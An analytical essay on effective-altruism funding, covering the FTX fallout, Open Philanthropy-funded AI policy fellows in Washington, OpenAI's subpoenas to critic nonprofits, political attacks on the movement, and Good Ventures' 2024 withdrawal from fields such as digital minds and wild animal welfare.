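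The finding is useful but doesn't settle the question Time had raised, because someone could have known nothing of the fraud and still had good reason to distrust Bankman-Fried. Effective Ventures acknowledged that "knowledge of criminal activity isn't the only concern". The inquiry was also about one organisation's relationship with FTX, whereas Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy. In 2024 critics were still asking for a broader inquiry, including in a post listed on the EA Forum's *FTX collapse* page, *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX*.

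In the leaders' defence, people with much more money at stake also missed the fraud. Ridge Barker, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg News, argued that nonprofits could not have been expected to find it when investors such as Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had investigated FTX and still invested. Former colleagues also often complain after a business dispute, and a leader who repeated their complaints in public might have spread false accusations.

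Two organisations, MITRE and the research site Our World in Data, turned the Future Fund down before the collapse. Our World in Data rejected $7.5 million after checking the offer. These decisions show that some organisations were willing to give up large sums when they had doubts. But neither would say what its doubts were, so the decisions don't show that a careful grantee could have detected the fraud.

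Barker's argument works better for grantees than for the people who ran the fund. Even without proof of a crime, a researcher deciding whether to leave a job for a Future Fund grant could have asked for all the money in advance or kept another offer open, had they known that the donor's former colleagues considered him dishonest. If Time's account is right, Beckstead and MacAskill had heard such warnings before they invited thousands of people to apply, and they could at least have told applicants how much the fund depended on one man's business.

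Effective Ventures later tightened its checks on donors. It also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, because the collapse had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many within one legal structure. Its chief executive promised to share lessons that were not legally privileged and encouraged others to do the same. Such accounts can be valuable, but whoever writes them chooses what to leave out. Without the Mintz report, readers cannot compare them with the messages the investigators saw.

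## Funded policy staff in Washington and the demands to disclose who pays them

After FTX failed, AI policy groups depended even more on Good Ventures. Some of its money supported people working inside government. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The offices did not pay for this expert help, and critics wanted to know what the donors received in return.

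### CSET, RAND and Horizon

Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019. By 2021 Open Philanthropy had given it $97 million, almost all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Several of its early staff later took influential jobs. Matheny served in the Biden White House and then became chief executive of RAND. Benjamin Buchanan, who directed CSET's CyberAI project, also went to the White House. Remco Zwetsloot, who studied the AI workforce at CSET, left to start the Horizon fellowship.

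RAND is much older and gets most of its income from government agencies, so it depends far less on any one donor. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That sum may overlap with the $26.7 million in general support listed on Good Ventures' tax return for the year to June 2023.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, and pays them while they work in government or at think tanks. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he had met many technical experts at CSET who could not break into policy work. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme, provided almost $3 million for its 2022 class, and then gave Horizon grants to set up as a separate nonprofit.

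Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 percent. The next two funders, National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million), both host donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show whose money it was. The Silicon Valley foundation once hosted an Open Philanthropy fund, but it also hosts funds for many unrelated donors. If Moskovitz and Tuna had given all $14 million, their total share would be about 86 percent.

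Horizon also makes grants. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 for TechCongress and $150,000 for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The last two run their own government fellowships, so a count of Horizon fellows may miss some people the same donors helped place.

### How a fellow gets the job, and who is in charge

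Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice about the 2027 class. From January to March, the fellows take a part-time remote course on how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. They then choose which offices to approach. Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice, and most fellows get several offers.

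Once a placement starts, Horizon pays junior fellows $78,000 a year, fellows $130,000 and a new class of senior fellows at least $190,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks. In 2023, most fellows got $105,000, and Zwetsloot said Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

Horizon reports that more than 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The programme may therefore have its largest effect after Horizon stops paying them, when they are ordinary officials and no disclosure rule for fellows covers them.

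The host office supervises and directs all of a fellow's work. Horizon takes no policy positions, and its fundraising policy is to refuse money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. These rules are a good safeguard against a donor who gives instructions, but they can't rule out bias in selection, because hosts choose only among people Horizon has already picked.

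The ethics rules depend on where the fellow works. Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, usually for up to two years at a time. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars these staff from working on a matter in which they or their home employer have a financial interest. This restriction does not automatically extend to the financial interests of the employer's donors. A fellow on Horizon's payroll would have to stay out of a decision about a contract for Horizon, but not one affecting a company in which a Horizon donor owned shares.

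The House allows fellowships paid for by outside groups if they are mainly educational, and tells offices not to give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor. The Senate requires offices to report who pays a long-term fellow and how much. A report on a Horizon fellow would name Horizon but not its donors.

### Politico's investigation

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's work on AI with three other senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed that the government license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland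 Security and for two congressional committees that were helping to develop AI rules.

Politico inferred that these fellows belonged to a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this focus would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. Many of the people Politico interviewed also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

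Zwetsloot answered that his relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start and that fellows and their hosts set their own agendas. He pointed to fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on Russian biotechnology, though he had reason to pick examples that suited his case. On the fellows who came from AI companies, he said that some former employees were quite critical of those companies. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it was incubating the programme.

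Politico documented the placements well, but its claim about influence needed different evidence, such as a memo in which a fellow argued for a provision that later appeared in a bill. Lazzaro went further and presented the fellowship as a case of "commercial motives shaping our regulations". Open Philanthropy had taken no shares in OpenAI, but Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and the senators' constituents could reasonably have wanted to know about that financial interest. It may not have motivated the grants, however, since Open Philanthropy began funding CSET two years before Anthropic existed.

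### RAND and the letter to the standards agency

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Biden's October executive order on AI, including a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. RAND confirmed that its staff had advised on the order but denied that donors direct its work.

The same month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute. They objected that NIST planned to fund outside research but had not publicly announced a competition or explained how it would choose recipients. They also doubted the quality of much AI safety research, which they called "self-referential", and wanted NIST to hold it to the usual scientific standards. The letter did not name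 RAND, but Politico reported that RAND was one of the planned partners. NIST said it was considering a competitive process.

The committee's demand was narrower than the critics' demands to Horizon. The committee asked a public agency to explain how it would spend public money, which would be a fair request no matter who had funded RAND.

In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz sent a series of letters to federal agencies about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He named Moskovitz and argued that AI fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". Cruz has chaired the Senate Commerce Committee since January 2025, which gives him much more power to demand records than he had then. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked about the letters for an April 2026 article.

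### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable mission for profit. In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas in that lawsuit to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits outside the case. Most of them had criticised OpenAI or questioned its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. They included Encode, The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

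*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In the first, OpenAI asked about Encode's funders and any communications with Musk. In the second, it demanded, among other things, all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a California bill that required more transparency from large AI companies and protected whistleblowers. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics, in an account that Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #15*.

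*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) recounts that on 19 August a man with legal documents knocked on the door of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project. The group had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. The Decoder reported that Johnston's subpoena was nearly identical and covered all communications with journalists and lawmakers.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said it was standard for a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested changes to align it with other standards.

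Kwon's explanation accounts fairly well for the questions about Musk. Encode had formally supported Musk's side in court, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But Musk's suit was about OpenAI's structure and its promises to donors, so it is hard to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's private messages about a state bill. The demand to The Midas Project also went far beyond asking who funded it. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

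Encode and The Midas Project both denied receiving any funding from Musk. Johnston said his group would gladly have told OpenAI this if it had asked, and had once written that Musk ran his own AI company so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Calvin formally objected and refused to hand over his communications. By his account, OpenAI never responded, so no judge ruled on the objection. He noted that a magistrate judge in the case had criticised OpenAI's handling of evidence requests more generally, but this was not a ruling on the nonprofits' subpoenas.

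A subpoena can do damage even if nobody enforces it. Johnston said insurers turned down The Midas Project because of the news coverage, and the San Francisco Foundation complained that the subpoenas could slow legal challenges to OpenAI. The Musk case went to trial in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk at the trial about his own financial support for the company.

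### The political attacks of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of these organisations' money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and considers the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

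Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but posed "some unprecedented risks", and said it supported nonpartisan work to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said most people worried about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers these donors talk about most.

Grant records show that Weiss-Blatt's basic point about concentrated funding is right, but Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow from it. The $1 billion covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, so it includes technical research that few members of the public see. As evidence that the money had changed opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, including how freely people can criticise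 a technology the government promotes.

Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) covered criticism of Sacks's own holdings the following month. His AI investments leave him open to the same objection he raised against the donors, though they don't make his claims about the donors wrong.

According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, Sacks wrote in March 2026 that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended, and his post got nearly 60 million views. In April the Washington Examiner published the documents about Buchanan's hiring. By then Republicans were accusing the network both of helping one AI company and of trying to stop AI altogether. Both accusations could be partly true if strict rules hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, but critics seldom reconciled them.

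The attacks became something like an official line in September. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous". *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported critics' claims of a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy. Two days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar accusation about groups backed by Anthropic's allies. Some of the coverage also discussed reporters whose salaries AI safety donors help to pay.

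The officials were attacking a set of ideas more than particular grants or staff. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggested that the attacks were a way to discredit public worry about AI before it led to legislation. This does not seem to have worked, since 63 percent of Americans in a Politico poll that month thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

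### What other political spenders have to disclose

Donors who pay for policy staff face weaker disclosure rules than donors to some campaign groups, but the rules are at least as strict as those for most company-funded advocacy groups.

| Who spends the money | What the public can see | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| A charity that pays fellows, such as Horizon | Income, spending and top salaries, in a yearly tax return | Donors' names, unless the donors publish them |
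| A social welfare group, such as Public First Action | A similar tax return | Donors' names, in most cases |
| A super PAC, which can spend without limit on elections | Its spending and everyone who gives more than $200 a year | Who funds a nonprofit that donates to it |
| A company that lobbies | Quarterly spending, subjects and lobbyists' names | What it asked for in each meeting |

Because of these rules, Lazzaro could report that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. No equivalent filing exists for the cost of placing fellows in government. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, has to name its donors, who include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

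Groups that favour regulation also use the less open forms. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The public knows that Anthropic gave the group $20 million because Anthropic announced it. Such conservative projects need donors other than Good Ventures, which avoids some right-of-centre policy work.

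Critics are asking Horizon to disclose more than the law requires of a trade association, as its defenders could point out. But a trade association's lobbyist doesn't work in a senator's office. Someone who does can see drafts and advise on them every day, often without the people affected knowing who pays the salary. Horizon already publishes its fellows' names and past placements. The host offices could easily add the subjects each fellow works on, and Horizon could name the donors behind the $14 million from donor-advised fund hosts, if those donors agreed. The argument for privacy is stronger for grantees in danger than for people who advise elected officials.

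### Did funded staff change policy?

If the fellows Politico reported on had much influence, one would expect to see it in the Senate. Blumenthal's licensing proposal did not pass. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published an AI plan that called for $32 billion a year in non-defence AI research and left most regulation to committees. Three of the four had employed funded fellows, yet the plan disappointed many people who wanted binding safety rules. The fellows may have improved details or prevented something worse, but nobody has shown that they moved the senators toward the donors' main concerns.

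The link is much clearer for Biden's executive order, because RAND confirmed that its staff had advised on it. But the officials who approved the reporting requirement may have wanted it anyway, since large AI companies had promised the White House that summer to test their models and share safety information. Trump repealed the order after returning to office. In May 2026, his White House was considering whether the government should review AI models before release, according to The Verge's *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (2026). That would go further than Biden's reporting requirement, and the idea is hard to attribute to staff who left with Biden.

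Sacks's opponents did not need a donor network to defeat him in Congress, which twice failed to ban state AI rules (LexisNexis, 2025). Trump then signed an order that threatened to cut federal funding to states that passed such laws. Some of the loudest complaints about the technology industry came from Trump's own side, including his former strategist Steve Bannon.

The best evidence of influence is the Biden administration's October 2022 limits on exports of advanced chips to China. CSET had published research in favour of such controls, and Semafor described Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the policy. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker later listed the controls as an example of concrete progress on AI risk, and credited most of that progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, largely behind the scenes.

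The Washington Examiner's documents also show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was at the White House and that the federal government reimbursed the university every month, which weakens the idea that a donor paid for his government work. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them.

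Anthropic's interest is also a weak explanation. The Examiner cites a letter in which Anthropic urged the government to keep export controls, but the letter dates from 2025, more than two years after Biden's first controls. Trump's first administration had also restricted chip sales to China on national security grounds, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' ties to industry. The group says Sacks later helped reverse this policy and allow some sales.

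CSET's funding probably mattered, since it paid for several years of research on chips and gave future officials time to become experts. A government already worried about China then had detailed proposals to work from and people who could carry them out. Determining how much difference they made would require drafts and meeting notes from 2022, but the documents the Examiner obtained mainly concern how the White House hired and paid Buchanan.

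## Good Ventures leaves some fields in 2024 without naming them

Good Ventures helped build fields such as the study of AI and national security, and it can shrink a field by leaving it. On 14 June 2024, the foundation announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", but neither it nor Open Philanthropy published a list. Grantees who would lose money already knew, but anyone else who worked in these fields, or hoped to enter or fund them, had to piece the list together from comments on an internet forum.

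### The announcement

Good Ventures said the sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. Based on its payments in the year to June 2023, 5 percent would have been roughly $16 million a year. By default, the foundation would also enter no new causes in the near term.

Good Ventures said rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", because every new cause took up its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to concentrate on work its leaders felt "more bought in" on. It apologised for any harm to grantees and said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". It accepted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, and hoped other donors would take some of them.

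The foundation stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made this decision. Berger (2024) shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* and apologized for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. He warned that staff would now set a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. He also called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks.

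Open Philanthropy had long planned to advise other donors once Good Ventures was giving as much as it wanted to each year, and Berger wrote that the exits had brought this plan forward. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* later described 2024 as "a major change in our direction" and reported early success with other funders. It attributed the timing to Good Ventures nearing its spending target.

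The 5 percent figure probably understates the change because it covers only work that Good Ventures was already funding. The foundation had also decided against fields it might otherwise have entered. The only one Berger named was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this as a new focus area, so most of what researchers lost was possible future funding.

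### The list that readers assembled

Readers soon asked which sub-causes Good Ventures was leaving. One small donor pointed out that other funders and people planning new organisations needed to know where money would be short. Another reader listed wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds, and gene editing. Someone else asked where this information came from. Habryka added Lightcone and other work associated with the rationality community, a network centred on LessWrong. Its members try to reason more accurately and were among the first to worry about advanced AI.

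When one reader feared that Good Ventures was taking money from animals to spend on AI, the reply was that the farm animal budget would stay the same and that some of the areas Good Ventures was leaving were in AI. The reply didn't name those areas.

The lack of a list also made it harder for other donors to help. Berger had invited funders interested in digital minds to get in touch, but a donor who cared about wild animals would not have learned from his post that the field was about to lose its largest supporter. Months later, someone was still trying to collect this information by asking grantees directly in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The questioner praised both organisations and said the question was not a dig.

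Even Open Philanthropy's own statements became harder to interpret. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog tried to correct misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy staff did or didn't fund, and a reader asked whether to infer anything from the fact that his explanation didn't mention Good Ventures. By then, staff approval was a weaker sign that Good Ventures would pay.

Participants also disagreed about whether staff could look for other donors. One anonymous commenter had heard that leaders told staff "we are not doing XYZ anymore" and did not suggest that they might find the money elsewhere. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to funding these areas with a new partner and that he had invited such partners twice in his post. The anonymous account may reflect what some staff understood, but Berger was in a much better position to know the policy.

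Moskovitz defended the lack of detail by writing that "additional information is used as additional attack surface area". By attacks he mainly meant effective altruists' arguments about exactly what Good Ventures would and wouldn't fund. He described the movement's attitude as "give an inch, fight a mile", and chose to be "less legible instead".

His worry was reasonable, since even the short announcement drew more than 140 comments. But in many of them, people were trying to find out what the policy was. Protecting grantees' privacy would have been a better reason to publish less. When another foundation later rescued some of the affected animal charities, it reportedly published no list because at least one of them feared that being named would hurt its reputation. Good Ventures could have left such grantees unnamed and still named the fields.

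### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics at length in the thread. He has since deleted his account, so the forum shows his comments as anonymous, but readers can usually identify them from their content and the replies.

Much of his explanation was about the energy he spent on nearly every cause, which he found harder to spend when he lacked conviction. Good Ventures' work in national politics made him anxious about retaliation, but he believed in it enough to put up with the stress. After years of thought he was still not convinced that money for insects was better spent than money for chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about insects "take the wheel".

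Moskovitz also felt he could not escape responsibility for what grantees did, "reputationally or otherwise". "I can't know all our grantees", he wrote. He said many people in San Francisco disliked him and Tuna for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Their only connection to him was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Boudin. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but a public clarification helped only a little.

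This experience made Moskovitz doubt that an intermediary could solve the problem. One reader suggested that Good Ventures give an independent regranter a large endowment and let it fund unusual work. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, and his team had told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that he didn't control the later grants.

His last reason was that he had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust the process by default. The foundation had first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem", but he found that his impressions when approving a grant did not predict the outcomes that later bothered him. He added that he did not "sufficiently trust OPs judgement either". Because Open Philanthropy existed largely so that he and Tuna would not have to study each grant themselves, his distrust affected far more than the abandoned sub-causes.

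Habryka had guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that the donors opposed work that might harm their reputation or was "weird" in a way that might cause them other problems. Moskovitz at first said the second part was basically right. He thought digital minds, for example, could make people associate AI safety with conscious machines and "Terminator scenarios". He withdrew the remark when readers took it to mean that he cared only about publicity. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame", because attention, capacity for stress and political influence were also limited.

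He was right that no single motive covers all these cases. He was unconvinced by insect welfare. He considered digital minds a legitimate moral concern but worried about how the subject would affect other work, and he wanted another funder to pay for it and explain it publicly. Knowing these differences would have helped a prospective donor, who might accept a risk to reputation but hesitate if Good Ventures had found the work unpersuasive.

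### Habryka's objections

Habryka argued that the new policy did more than reduce the number of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained one of Good Ventures' highest priorities, yet Open Philanthropy apparently could no longer recommend grants to it. He described the policy as "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions that people might arrive at". He asked Moskovitz to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, or to let Open Philanthropy do so.

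He also thought the policy would damage research. He wrote that the field was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions people could reach. The people he knew who studied digital minds had chosen the subject because they thought it would affect how AI turned out, for instance when developers had to decide how to control systems that might have their own interests. He also argued that unusual questions had attracted other wealthy donors, including Tallinn, Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, so the field would lose money as well as ideas if it dropped them.

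Moskovitz found it hard to believe that those donors had depended on Open Philanthropy's support for such work. He thought a different approach might have produced a much larger coalition, and suggested that Habryka treat the dispute as evidence of how the people he hoped to attract saw these ideas.

The two also disagreed about "decoupling", the rationality community's practice of judging an idea separately from its associations and from its holder's other opinions. Moskovitz thought it had become a "purity test" that welcomed people with extreme opinions as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. Habryka replied that the community listened to such people on particular questions but was very selective about whom it respected.

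Some participants connected this to Manifest, a forecasting conference that critics had accused of inviting speakers with racist views. One argued that blaming the rationality community for the conference was unfair. An organiser later said that Manifest had never received Open Philanthropy money and guessed that its choice of speakers made it too risky.

Moskovitz's own words suggest that public criticism was not his only concern. He did not want to find that someone he loathed had been given a platform and that, in his words, "I paid for the platform". A donor could feel this way even if no journalist noticed the grant.

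By the end, the two largely agreed on what the policy was. Moskovitz wrote that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to drop the areas causing trouble. He would rather lose some potential value than remain responsible for the community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (a good expected effect). Habryka thanked him for the explanation and, without accusing anyone of lying, said the original post could have made the "blacklist nature" of the policy clearer.

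Habryka was arguing partly about his own organisation's income, and he believed that the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world", so readers had good reason to discount his view of whether the policy was wise. But Moskovitz's reply mostly supports his description of the policy. Someone who had read only about "a handful of sub-causes" would not have guessed that an AI safety organisation could lose its funding because of the community it belonged to.

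Habryka also warned that people would become afraid to think carefully about unpopular subjects. Moskovitz trusted Habryka's description of how people felt and accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He wrote that he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Habryka offered to give him further examples. A donor's admission is unusual evidence of a chilling effect, but Moskovitz based his on Habryka's account of other people's feelings, and neither of them named a paper or project that someone had dropped.

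### The claim that grants had to look safe

In an April 2025 podcast interview, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton, 2025), Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Habryka claimed that from then on, a good project with little reputational risk could still fail to get funding, because the risk had to be obviously low and Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

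The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided, which neither they nor Habryka liked. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. Berger had described the change more mildly in the 2024 thread. He wrote that staff had always submitted their grants for review and would now face "somewhat more constraints". He expected staff to disagree about how serious the drawbacks of these constraints were, but agreed that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on this decision.

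Habryka's account of how the policy worked is plausible. It fits Berger's warning about grants that drew on Good Ventures' attention, and Moskovitz had himself said that finding time to judge grantees was "precisely the problem". If staff can seldom explain a difficult case to the donor, they will probably propose fewer difficult cases. The donor may never learn what is lost through this caution, because the rejected projects don't reach him. But Habryka did not work at Open Philanthropy. Internal assessments of projects that staff rated highly and then decided not to recommend would be stronger evidence.

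Habryka's account of the motive is less convincing. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a reader pointed out that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected this explanation as too simple. The reader tentatively suggested that Moskovitz felt morally responsible for bad grants, found it draining to answer for work he had no time to examine, and hoped new funders would share that burden. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but had confirmed the broad outline. Another commenter called the interview "a self-indulgent whinge" and thought it helped explain why the funders had lost interest in Lightcone.

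### Who lost money and who replaced it

Animal charities provide the clearest evidence of the effects, because several published details of their budgets.

| Organisation | Dependence on Open Philanthropy | Known replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | About $2 million a year, half its budget, until June 2026 | About $1 million pledged for the rest of 2026 |
| New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program | Funding until August 2025 | About $200,000 a year for roughly 18 more months |
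| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80–90 percent of its funding, until the end of 2025 | About one more year of funding |
| Rethink Priorities | Much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals | Insect work funded through 2026, and a later grant of $214,678 |

Most of the replacement money came from The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, which had launched the year before. It made a non-binding commitment to support, through 2026, all the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer fund. Good Ventures had hoped other donors would step in this way, and the commitment also gives some support to Habryka's description of McCaleb as a donor attracted by unusual ideas.

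The rescue funding was temporary and covered only groups that Open Philanthropy had already funded for this work. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and conducts research on wild animal welfare, calculated that the pledge would extend its reserves by three months at its current spending, or by five if it cut its budget by 40 percent. It saw a low chance of support from The Navigation Fund beyond 2027. It expected to keep most of its staff but cut its grants to academic researchers by 50–80 percent. It also tried to raise $240,000 from people giving $10,000 or less, to avoid depending so heavily on one donor again. Its target budget for 2026 was $4.1 million, about what it had been spending.

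Good Ventures ended its support for these groups gradually. Wild Animal Initiative would still receive the rest of a $6 million grant that ran for two more years. Longterm Wiki's *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* reproduces Open Philanthropy's record of a $200,000 "exit grant" to the university programme in July 2024. A Rethink Priorities staff member wrote that projects outside the insect programme had no secure funding. The replacement grant in the table, from the Animal Welfare Fund's *July to December 2025* round, was for a programme leader and a flexible fund for work on insects, shrimp and wild animals.

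Digital minds research found new money fairly quickly. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a consortium that Longview launched in May 2025 with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic. The consortium offered research fellowships, support for career changes and grants for applied projects. Longview opened another round in 2026 that also covered the legal position of AI systems, and its *Request for Proposals* closed to applications on 24 July. The research continued, but nobody has shown whether these funds replaced all that Good Ventures might have given. The staff member at Rethink Priorities thought the organisation had also lost significant funding for digital minds, but called this estimate speculative.

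Lightcone turned mainly to Tallinn's money.

### The reopening in October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy posted an update in the discussion of the original announcement, saying that Good Ventures would again support work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of conservative AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on the long-run future, but would judge these case by case for the time being. Open Philanthropy hoped to develop clearer guidelines later. It did not consider the news "a huge update", because it could by then direct more money from other donors.

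This came less than 16 months after the exit. Reconsidering so soon may be sensible for a foundation, but researchers can't enter and leave a field that fast. Someone who gave up on digital minds in 2024 might have taken another job or started a different doctorate by the time the money returned. The update also didn't mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationality community, so people in those fields could not tell whether Good Ventures had rejected those fields again or not reconsidered them.

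### What a large donor owes a field

Moskovitz and Tuna had no duty to fund this work forever. If one grant committed a donor to permanent support, donors would avoid new fields, and groups with unusual ideas and no track record would suffer first. A donor may also learn that a cause was a mistake, or stop believing in it. One participant in the thread thought it healthier for projects to have funders who wholeheartedly supported them, and expected the best of the abandoned projects to find such funders. Moskovitz complained that people blamed him even for things he didn't fund, though nearly everyone else gave nothing to the same causes.

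Moskovitz also had not wanted to be the only large donor. When FTX began giving, he thought the movement was finally getting more funders, and after its collapse he became "quite fixated" on the problem. He wrote that his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other funders. He offered to leave its board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. He and Tuna are still on the board.

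But Good Ventures' size gave it obligations that a small donor would not have. A charity can usually absorb the loss of a foundation that supplies 5 percent of its budget. The Shrimp Welfare Project received 80–90 percent of its money from one source, so losing that source could have closed it. Another commenter compared the exit to mass layoffs, for which US law requires more notice because many people lose similar jobs at once and must compete for the few that remain. Grantees in an abandoned field likewise all turn to the same few donors. The commenter did not think past grants bound a funder, but thought it should be patient with groups that had grown because of its support.

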